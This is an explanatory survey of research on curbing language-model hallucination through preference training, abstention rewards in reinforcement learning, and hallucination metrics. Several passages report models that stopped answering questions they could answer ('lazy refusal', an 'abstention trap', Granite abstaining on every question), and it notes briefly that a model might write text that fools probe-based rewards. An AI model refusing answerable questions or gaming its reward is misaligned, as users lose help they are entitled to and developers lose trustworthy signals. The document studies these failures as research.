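Training on the rankings produced more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than supervised fine-tuning, so the gain did not come from saying less. Compared with Meta's chat version, the trained model made two fewer correct claims and over four fewer incorrect ones. Human checkers also found that the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% in an earlier Llama model trained this way.

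The answers became plainer, and GPT-4 rated most of a sample as less conversational than before. Tian and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters, on people and illnesses that have Wikipedia pages. For subjects without a reliable reference, they tried ranking answers by the model's confidence. This worked for biographies, but in the older Llama model it raised the number of incorrect medical claims per answer from 6.3 to 6.9.

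FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) also trains for factuality. Its supervised stage replaces human-written answers to factual questions with text from the base model, in the hope that the trained model will write only what it knows. But base models invent facts, and Becker et al. found no benefit from this stage. After it, 34.0% of claims in biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test FLAME's preference training.

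More recent work has kept the preference stage. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each answer true or false to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is less factual. Even general preference training can help. Becker and colleagues tested the versions of OLMo 3 7B that its developers released after each training stage. Preference training raised the share of biographical claims that were supported from 30.7% to 45.7%. Refusals rose from 9 to 200, but the total number of supported claims also rose. On a broader set of subjects, about half of them without Wikipedia pages, the supported share fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.6%.

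### The familiar-name pathway

A few thousand examples cannot cover every fact a model doesn't know, but they may not need to if the model already has an internal signal of what is familiar. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

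"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes features that are active by default when someone asks the model a question and that promote a reply declining to answer. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default, so the model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The invented name Michael Batkin leaves the default in place, and the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model said that he played chess.

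The pathway can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. It had apparently recognised his name strongly enough to suppress the default refusal, although it could not recall his papers. These are case studies of one model, so they don't show how many hallucinations arise this way. They would help explain why "I don't know" labels work, since fine-tuning would only have to connect an existing familiarity signal to a refusal.

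A separate experiment is consistent with this account but does not test the pathway directly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on a model's associations with the subject from errors that don't. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he spent much of his career, is an error by association, while saying he was born in Tokyo is not. The researchers trained a LLaMA model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made errors without such an association, and it then refused 82% of new questions of the same sort. Training on errors by association generalised poorly, even to other errors by association. Refusal is therefore harder to teach when the model has learned about the subject but not the fact, which is where a familiar name would suppress the default.

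### Whether refusal carries over to new subjects

Zhang, Diao and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" because models that learned it on some tasks also used it on others. They scored models out of 100 on how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On factual questions from new domains, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78.1 to 74.6.

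The R-Tuning models also refused between 87% and 99% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer. Those tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which lets readers work out how often their models refused each kind.

| Unanswerable questions based on | Unanswerable refused: ordinary fine-tuning | Unanswerable refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused: ordinary fine-tuning | Answerable refused: Recall Rewrite |
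|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with made-up nouns | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Refusal carried over from general instruction examples to these unusual questions, but much of the change was that the model became more likely to refuse any question. On false premises, refusals rose more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, but on invented concepts the model became better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

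*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that training a model to refuse dangerous requests and then training it on questions it could not answer substantially reduced both its general ability and its correct answers. Training in the reverse order preserved both.

A learned refusal may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable, and half did not. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model no longer refused any unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message.

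## Changing the rewards in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning requires the developer to decide beforehand which questions a model should decline. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines whether the model comes to answer or abstain more often. A developer can therefore change how often the model abstains by changing a single number in the reward, though the effect is hard to control.

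### How right-or-wrong rewards train abstention away

A common training method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model tries the same question several times, and a grader gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. How much the probability changes depends on the attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

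Suppose a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. In eight attempts at a question, a model gives one right answer and five wrong ones, and says "I don't know" twice. The average reward is 0.125. The right answer has an advantage of 2.65, while each wrong answer and each abstention has an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages abstaining just as strongly as being wrong. If none of the eight attempts is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Abstention therefore becomes rarer whenever a guess succeeds, and nothing in this reward scheme makes it more common. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, it also abstains less on questions it cannot answer.

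In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with this reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 6.0% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on 32.5%, and afterwards neither abstained on any. Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it answered more questions correctly, but Qwen's rose from 44.5% to 63.0% because it guessed at the questions it used to decline.

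Even Qwen became more accurate, getting 37.0% of all questions right instead of 23.0%, and the share of its attempted answers that were wrong fell slightly, from 66% to 63%. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore improve a model's risk-coverage curve while leaving the model at the end where it answers everything.

### Mixing in unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that models also declined fewer unanswerable math problems after reinforcement finetuning. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on problems with no solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the trained models declined fewer than 10% of the questions in each of three unanswerable test sets.

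The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version omits "starting with 1". A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered that 37 was erased. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does give the stated average, but so does erasing 21 from the numbers 18 to 52. The model trained on the mixture replied that it didn't know.

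"I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on an altered problem and 0 on an ordinary one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B when altered problems made up 10% of the mixture.

| Test | Ordinary training | With altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Altered competition problems declined | 1% | 73% |
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 1% | 81% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 1% | 94% |
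| School word problems solved (GSM8K) | 90% | 88% |
| 2023 competition problems solved (AMC) | 55% | 47% |

If users asked 100 of the unanswerable word problems and 100 of the school ones, the model would give 80 fewer unfounded answers and two fewer right ones. Refusing at random would have lost far more right answers, so the model had become much better at choosing which questions to answer. Accuracy on answerable problems fell more when the problems were harder or when altered problems made up more of the training set. When half the training set was unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on answerable tests fell from 36% to 25%.

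This remedy teaches a model to recognize questions that have no answer, including factual questions that nobody could answer, such as where all aliens are located. It does not reward abstaining when an answer exists but the model lacks it, because abstaining on an ordinary problem still earns 0 and a guess might earn 1.

### A separate reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows both rewards for the same eight attempts as before.

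| Attempt | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2.65 | 2.12 |
| Each of the five wrong answers | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| Each of the two abstentions | −0.38 | 0.71 |

Training now encourages abstention on this question, as it does whenever a group contains more wrong answers than right ones. This matches the 50% confidence threshold that goes with a penalty of 1.

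Across four sets of questions without retrieved documents, TruthRL lowered Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. When the model had retrieved documents, its right answers on CRAG, another factual benchmark, rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and its wrong ones fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Withholding answers cannot increase the number of right ones, so the model's curve must have improved. Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to the model better recognizing the limits of its knowledge. However, in the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues described earlier, a simple confidence filter on the untrained model chose which answers to withhold about as well as TruthRL did, which suggests that better answers also account for part of the gain.

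The same reward did more damage in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. On Natural Questions, Qwen 2.5 7B abstained 83.0% of the time after three-way training, and its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. On biomedical questions, which were not in the training set, Llama's right answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0%.

### The MedMCQA experiment

A developer can also vary the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Raising r from 0 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 50% to 65%.

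In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of r on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. They added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the four options for each question. They trained Qwen-3-4B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B on about 8,000 questions and tested them on about 100. The figures are percentages of all test questions, and some rows do not add up to exactly 100.

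| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, four options | – | 67.5 | 32.5 | – | 46.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Untrained, five options | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
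| 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Neither model abstained when r was −0.5. The threshold predicts this, because even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. That is a loss of 29% of its right answers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the accuracy loss as not severe. Compared with the untrained model that could also choose "I don't know", which is the fairer comparison, training reduced wrong answers by 17.0 percentage points and right answers by 17.4. Training is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, Qwen's score per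 100 questions rises from −17 to 17. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the score stays at about 38.

Qwen reduced its wrong answers mainly by answering fewer questions. Of the answers it still gave, 82% were right, compared with 71% before, so it was withholding the answers that were more likely to be wrong. There is no sign that it got better at answering, because the version that never abstained got 60.6% right, compared with 67.5% for the untrained one. The test had so few questions that this gap could be due to chance, but the fall in wrong answers is too large for chance to explain.

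Granite's behaviour at 0.3 is close to what the reward encourages, though it looks absurd. A model that always abstains earns 30 points per 100 questions, while the more selective version of Granite, trained with a reward of 0, would earn about 32 under the same scoring. A weak model may gain almost no reward by finding the few questions it can answer reliably, even though a user would much prefer that it did.

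### Rewarding accurate confidence

A fixed reward for abstaining trains one threshold into the model, which suits only some users. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model answer every question and state its confidence, so that each user can apply a different threshold. The reward is:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts.

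Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. Stating either 100% or 20% would earn an average of 0.2. In general, if an answer has a chance q of being right, the model earns the most on average by stating q, and that average is q². Since q² rises with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

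Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared term alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one would create a similar flaw, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

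Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from many of them. Accuracy was 63.0% with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% with the new one. The new reward reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. On mathematics, the gap fell from 26 points to 10, again with almost no change in accuracy.

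The risk-coverage curve depends on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, so a smaller gap does not by itself improve it. On HotpotQA, the ordinarily trained model's stated confidence ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time, no better than chance. The new reward raised this to 69%. But the probabilities that the ordinary model gave to the words of its answers already ranked the right answer higher 72% of the time, so the training mostly made the model state information it already had. On six other sets of questions, stated confidence ranked the right answer higher 68% of the time and word probabilities 60%, so there the training did more than make the model state what its word probabilities already showed.

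The model still answers every question, so the number of wrong answers barely changes until someone applies a confidence threshold. An application that hides the stated confidence would present even the least certain answers as fact. Stated confidence was also less reliable on the six question sets not used in training, where the gap averaged 21 points. The model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

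### Adapting the reward to what the model knows

Models differ in which questions they can answer, and a model may learn new answers during training. KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, therefore sets the reward separately for each group of attempts at a question. If at least one attempt is right, KARL counts the question as known and gives a right answer 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention −1. If no attempt is right, an abstention gets 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. In the earlier example, one of eight attempts was right, so KARL would discourage abstaining, whereas the three-way reward encouraged it.

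Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to try, and half use the adapted reward, which keeps some abstention in its behaviour. In the second stage, all the questions use the adapted reward. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions:

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
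| Right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL gave more right answers than the untrained model while attempting far fewer questions, so it improved the curve. Its advantage over the three-way reward is less clear. KARL attempted 13 more questions in every 100 than the three-way version and got about 60% of the extra ones right, so the two could be at different points on a similar curve. For a user, the right-or-wrong version is best if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.5, KARL from 0.5 to 1.5, and the three-way version above that.

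Counting a question as known after one success also sets a low bar. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, eight attempts have a 57% chance of including a right answer, in which case training punishes abstention. *REIN* (2026), which uses a similar rule, acknowledges that the boundary between known and unknown questions depends on the current model, the number of attempts and the sampling settings.

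Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the success rate instead of a single success. They start from the three-way reward, calculate the advantages as usual, and then add this amount to the advantage of every abstention:

λ(1 − 2s)

In this formula, s is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right, and λ, usually 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. In the earlier example, s is 1/6, so each abstention's advantage rises by 0.67, from 0.71 to 1.37. If five of the six attempted answers had been right, the adjustment would have lowered the advantage by 0.67. Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward itself, but this also raised the group's average on hard questions, which weakened the signal for the rare right answers.

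The gains were very small. On a broad abstention benchmark, TIAR beat the three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, with nearly identical average accuracy, and the results come from a single training run. The gains were probably small partly because TIAR doesn't change the threshold for abstaining. The three-way reward already favours abstention when s is below 50%, and TIAR only strengthens that preference. A method by Wu and others, which Pan and colleagues discuss, does change the threshold. The user states a threshold t, and the reward for abstaining becomes 2t − 1, so the model can learn to be more cautious when the question requires it.

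### A search agent that can decline

When a model can use a search tool, what it finds partly determines whether it can answer a question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to search Wikipedia over several steps and tested it on three sets of questions that require combining several facts.

Fixed amounts of refusal data gave unpredictable results. When 10%, 20% or 30% of the supervised examples were refusals, the agent declined 11%, 13% and 11% of the test questions, respectively. Adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning was no more reliable. When 30% of the training set was unanswerable, an agent that started without supervised training on search declined 52% of questions, while one that had first learned from 5,000 example searches declined only 2%.

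Fixed rewards for abstaining failed in another way. Zhang and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When that amount was just 0.05, the agent without example searches declined 99.9% of questions. With no reward for abstaining, the same agent learned to answer 49% of questions correctly, which would have earned almost ten times as much reward as declining. Its refusals were therefore a failure of training, whereas Granite's were a sensible response to the reward. Zhang and colleagues blame "lazy refusal", in which the agent declines because that takes far less effort than a search of several steps. An agent that is still bad at searching can find the small, certain reward first and never learn to search well.

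Their own method sets the reward for abstaining at 1 − s^γ, where s is the share of attempts at that question that an ordinary trained agent gets right. A smaller exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, makes the agent more willing to answer. If s is 0.1, abstaining earns 0.9 when γ is 1 but only 0.37 when γ is 0.2. A second term lowers the reward if the agent abstains more often than these estimates imply, and raises it if the agent abstains less often. The table gives results for the agent that started with example searches. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other two columns.

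| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Adapted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Adapted, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

The adapted reward with γ at 0.2 produced about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, but four more right answers per 100 questions. Compared with no reward for abstaining, the adapted reward removed almost seven wrong answers for every right answer lost. The study did not test whether filtering the ordinary agent's answers by confidence would have done equally well, so training may only have moved the agent to a trade-off between wrong and right answers that it could already reach.

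### Collapse into refusal

A model can start refusing questions it can answer even when the reward for abstaining is zero. Gao and colleagues saw this with the three-way reward, which they say leads models into an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining has the higher advantage in every such group. With small training batches, Llama soon abstained on everything. All the attempts in a group then earned the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

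Che and colleagues explain why a model has such difficulty recovering. They represent its inclination to answer by a number v, and its resulting probability of answering by a. Most reinforcement learning also includes an *anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers expect to prevent drastic changes. For a single question, the combined push on v is:

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

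Here m is the average score from answering instead of abstaining, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the anchor. If answering loses points, m is negative and the reward pushes v down. The anchor pulls v back toward v₀, but a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward term and the anchor term. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the anchor has much force to make it start again.

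This would do little harm if each question had its own v, because the model would abstain only where answering loses points. But in practice questions share parameters, so if most training questions are too hard, the model also becomes less inclined to answer easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching it would think training was going well.

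Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen 2.5 1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right on 94% to 97% of attempts. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that training on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. A 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 more and then recovered, though they ran this test only once.

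GRPO adds a further problem once a model rarely answers. A group of eight then usually contains at most one answer, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the size of the penalty. One wrong answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A developer who chose a penalty of 9 to set a 90% threshold would get a 50% threshold instead.

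The collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, which helps explain why TruthRL avoided it in some settings. With retrieved documents, Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG even before training. On Natural Questions, where Gao and colleagues saw the collapse, Llama gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a confidence threshold only once the model is in use. Their method is close to that of Damani and colleagues but gives correctness more weight. Under the original formula, a model's average reward is q², which is nearly flat when q is close to zero, so the model gains almost nothing by improving on very hard questions. Doubling the reward for a right answer makes the average q + q², which still rises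 when q is near zero. In the 1.5B model, which had abstained under the three-way reward, this change raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from a small component attached to the model, so they did not test whether the model can report the same confidence in words.

### Models that never try abstaining

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so rewarding "I don't know" has no effect if the model never says it during training.

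Jha and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from multiple-choice questions to open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight attempts would contain an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

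They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach abstention before reinforcement learning, attaching "I don't know" to a random 30% of training questions. Granite now abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, but it got only 35% right. The version that never abstained would be better for any user whose penalty for a wrong answer is below about 3.9. Attaching "I don't know" to the questions Granite had got wrong, instead of a random set, worked even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues think this is because about 60% of the replies after that supervised stage were "I don't know", and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

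Gao and colleagues found that ordinary training can create the same problem. When they used only right-or-wrong rewards in KARL's first stage, Llama stopped abstaining, so the adapted reward in the second stage had no abstentions to strengthen. Llama finished with 55.5% right, 44.5% wrong and no abstentions. A lack of abstentions to strengthen may also explain why the search agent that learned from example searches ignored unanswerable questions, and why the smallest model in the study by Shi and colleagues declined 1% of altered problems when they made up 10% of its training set. That model declined about 90% of unanswerable questions on average when they made up 30%.

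A developer therefore has to keep the model abstaining often enough for training to reward abstention, but not so often that it becomes the default response. KARL's mixed first stage is the most convincing solution so far, because it preserved abstention without reducing the number of correct answers below the starting level.

### Using internal signals as the reward

All of these rewards need a grader that has the right answer. Long answers contain many claims, and checking each one with a web search is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity as a cheaper grader.

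Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web search to check claims in long answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B. *Probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, then learned to reproduce Gemini's labels. When a probe flags a claim as a likely hallucination, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and these scores are the rewards in Gemma's training. Each score costs about a ninetieth as much as Gemini's check.

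The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less by default. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text while Gemma was still writing, which led it to make fewer errors in what followed. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. An untrained Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so over half the benefit required no reinforcement learning. The total combines retractions, which reduce what the model says, with good corrections, which replace false claims with true ones, so it does not show how far the risk-coverage curve improved.

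During training, the probes run on a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model cannot raise its reward by altering the internal activity that the probes measure, though it could still learn to write text that the probes score incorrectly. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of models that retrieve documents and answer together. It bases the reward on the strength of signals in the attention heads and also keeps the scoring component fixed during training.

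### Larger models

The models trained in these experiments have between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, and frontier developers rarely publish the rewards they use. But advantages are calculated from rewards in the same way at any model size. If abstentions and wrong answers earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favor abstaining over answering wrongly, whether the model is small or frontier-scale.

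The drawbacks are less likely to carry over to larger models. Qwen-3-4B kept most of its right answers under a reward that made Granite-3.3-2B stop answering, but the two models come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference. Che and colleagues compared two sizes of the same model. Only the larger one recovered from the collapse, but a single run is weak evidence.

Better models are also less likely to meet the condition for collapse. Che and colleagues calculate that at least 33 frontier models tested on AA-Omniscience in 2025 scored below zero with a penalty of 1, so training on such questions would have pushed them towards refusal. Claude Fable 5.1 now answers 68% of the questions on the updated test correctly. If it answered everything, it would gain points on average with a penalty of 1 but lose them with any penalty above about 2.1. A developer who sets a high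 penalty to make a model very cautious, or who trains on harder questions, could still cause collapse.

As on AA-Omniscience, being larger does not seem to be enough for a model to know when to decline. Pan and colleagues compared their 8B model with three much larger commercial models on questions about recent or changing facts. A model with old information should decline some of these questions.

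| Model | Answerable questions right | Share declined when it should decline |
|---|---|---|
| TIAR (8B) | 52.3% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 81.8% | 19.6% |

The two most accurate models were the least likely to decline to answer when they should have. The models' training differed in many undisclosed ways, so the comparison cannot show that rewards caused the difference.

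## How to measure a partial improvement

Testers use different denominators to calculate hallucination rates. An accurate model that seldom declines to answer can have a higher or lower rate than a cautious one, depending on the denominator.

### Five rates from one result

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 factual questions, and it answers 60 correctly, answers 15 wrongly and abstains on 25. Each of the 75 answers is a short paragraph of eight claims, for a total of 600. Of these, 24 are false: the 15 wrong answers themselves and nine mistaken details. Three of the paragraphs that answer the question correctly contain at least one mistaken detail, so 18 responses contain a false claim.

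| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per question (the error rate) | 15/100 | 15% |
| Wrong answers per attempted answer (the risk) | 15/75 | 20% |
| Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | 15/40 | 37.5% |
| False claims per claim | 24/600 | 4% |
| Responses with at least one false claim | 18/100 | 18% |

A developer could truthfully report any figure from 4% to 37.5% as this model's hallucination rate. The per-claim rate is the lowest because most claims in a paragraph are background that the model usually gets right. The rate per question not answered correctly is the highest because its denominator leaves out the 60 questions the model answered correctly.

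### The three scores in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience uses the rate per question not answered correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The benchmark then has three main scores:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)
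- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many correct answers as incorrect ones. Partial answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not the numerator, so a model can lower its rate by giving an incomplete answer instead of a wrong one.

The table applies these definitions to three invented models that give no partial answers.

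| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 15 | 25 | 60% | 37.5% | 45 |
| Original after learning 20 more answers | 80 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 75% | 65 |
| A model that refuses almost everything | 1 | 1 | 98 | 1% | 1% | 0 |

The model that refuses almost everything is useless, yet it has a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 4%. The rate can also rise when a model gets better. After learning 20 more answers, the original model gives no more wrong answers than before, but its rate doubles because those wrong answers are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

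The hallucination rate is still useful for showing how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It does not show how many wrong answers users receive. The net score comes closer to that, but it doesn't distinguish a model with 60 correct answers and 15 incorrect ones from a model with 45 correct and none incorrect.

Readers can often work out the missing figures from two published ones. On the Artificial Analysis results page, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. That makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly.

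The refusal problem also affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that abstained on every question would get the full 5 points for its hallucination rate.

### A harder test with citations

AA-Omniscience tests short answers, while *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers in conversation. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, for a total of three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

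An automatic judge then looks for each cited source, reads the full text if necessary, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper says the test's answers should not change over time.

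Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented packages, functions and installation commands. A response containing even one counts as a hallucination. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions in each of the other three subjects and checked up to five claims per response.

These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Subject | Unit | Without web search | With web search |
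|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | Claims | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | Claims | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | Claims | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | Responses | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | Mixed | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The headline figures of about 60% and 30% are therefore averages of three per-claim rates and one per-response rate. Most of the improvement came from research and medicine. In programming, the rate was slightly higher with search, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

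When Opus answered research questions without search, 38.6% of its claims had a faulty reference and 83.9% went beyond what the cited source supported. Search reduced these figures to 7.0% and 29.5%. It helped the model cite real papers much more than it helped the model report them accurately. These figures do not measure how many claims were false, because a claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it.

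A test with only one turn would also miss how hallucination rates change over a conversation. On legal questions, hallucination became more common in later turns, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. In programming, hallucination became less common, which Fan and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions becoming narrower.

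The choice of unknown facts also affects how cautious a model seems. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. A developer who tested only invented names could conclude that a model abstains when it should, even if it often guesses about real people and works that were rare in its training data.

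### Why OpenAI reports much lower rates

OpenAI's tests on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations produce far lower figures. Aigazine reports, citing the company's system card, that GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims at a rate of about 0.8% and that about 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. On HalluHard, the same model had a hallucination rate of 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it.

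The denominator explains little of this gap, because HalluHard also counts claims in three of its four subjects. The main reason is probably that people often ask ChatGPT about well-documented subjects, while HalluHard's questions require detail from specialist texts. LongFact also checks long answers claim by claim, but its topics are well covered on the web, and Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models got down to about 1% on it even without search. HalluHard also requires the cited source to support the claim, which raises its rates further.

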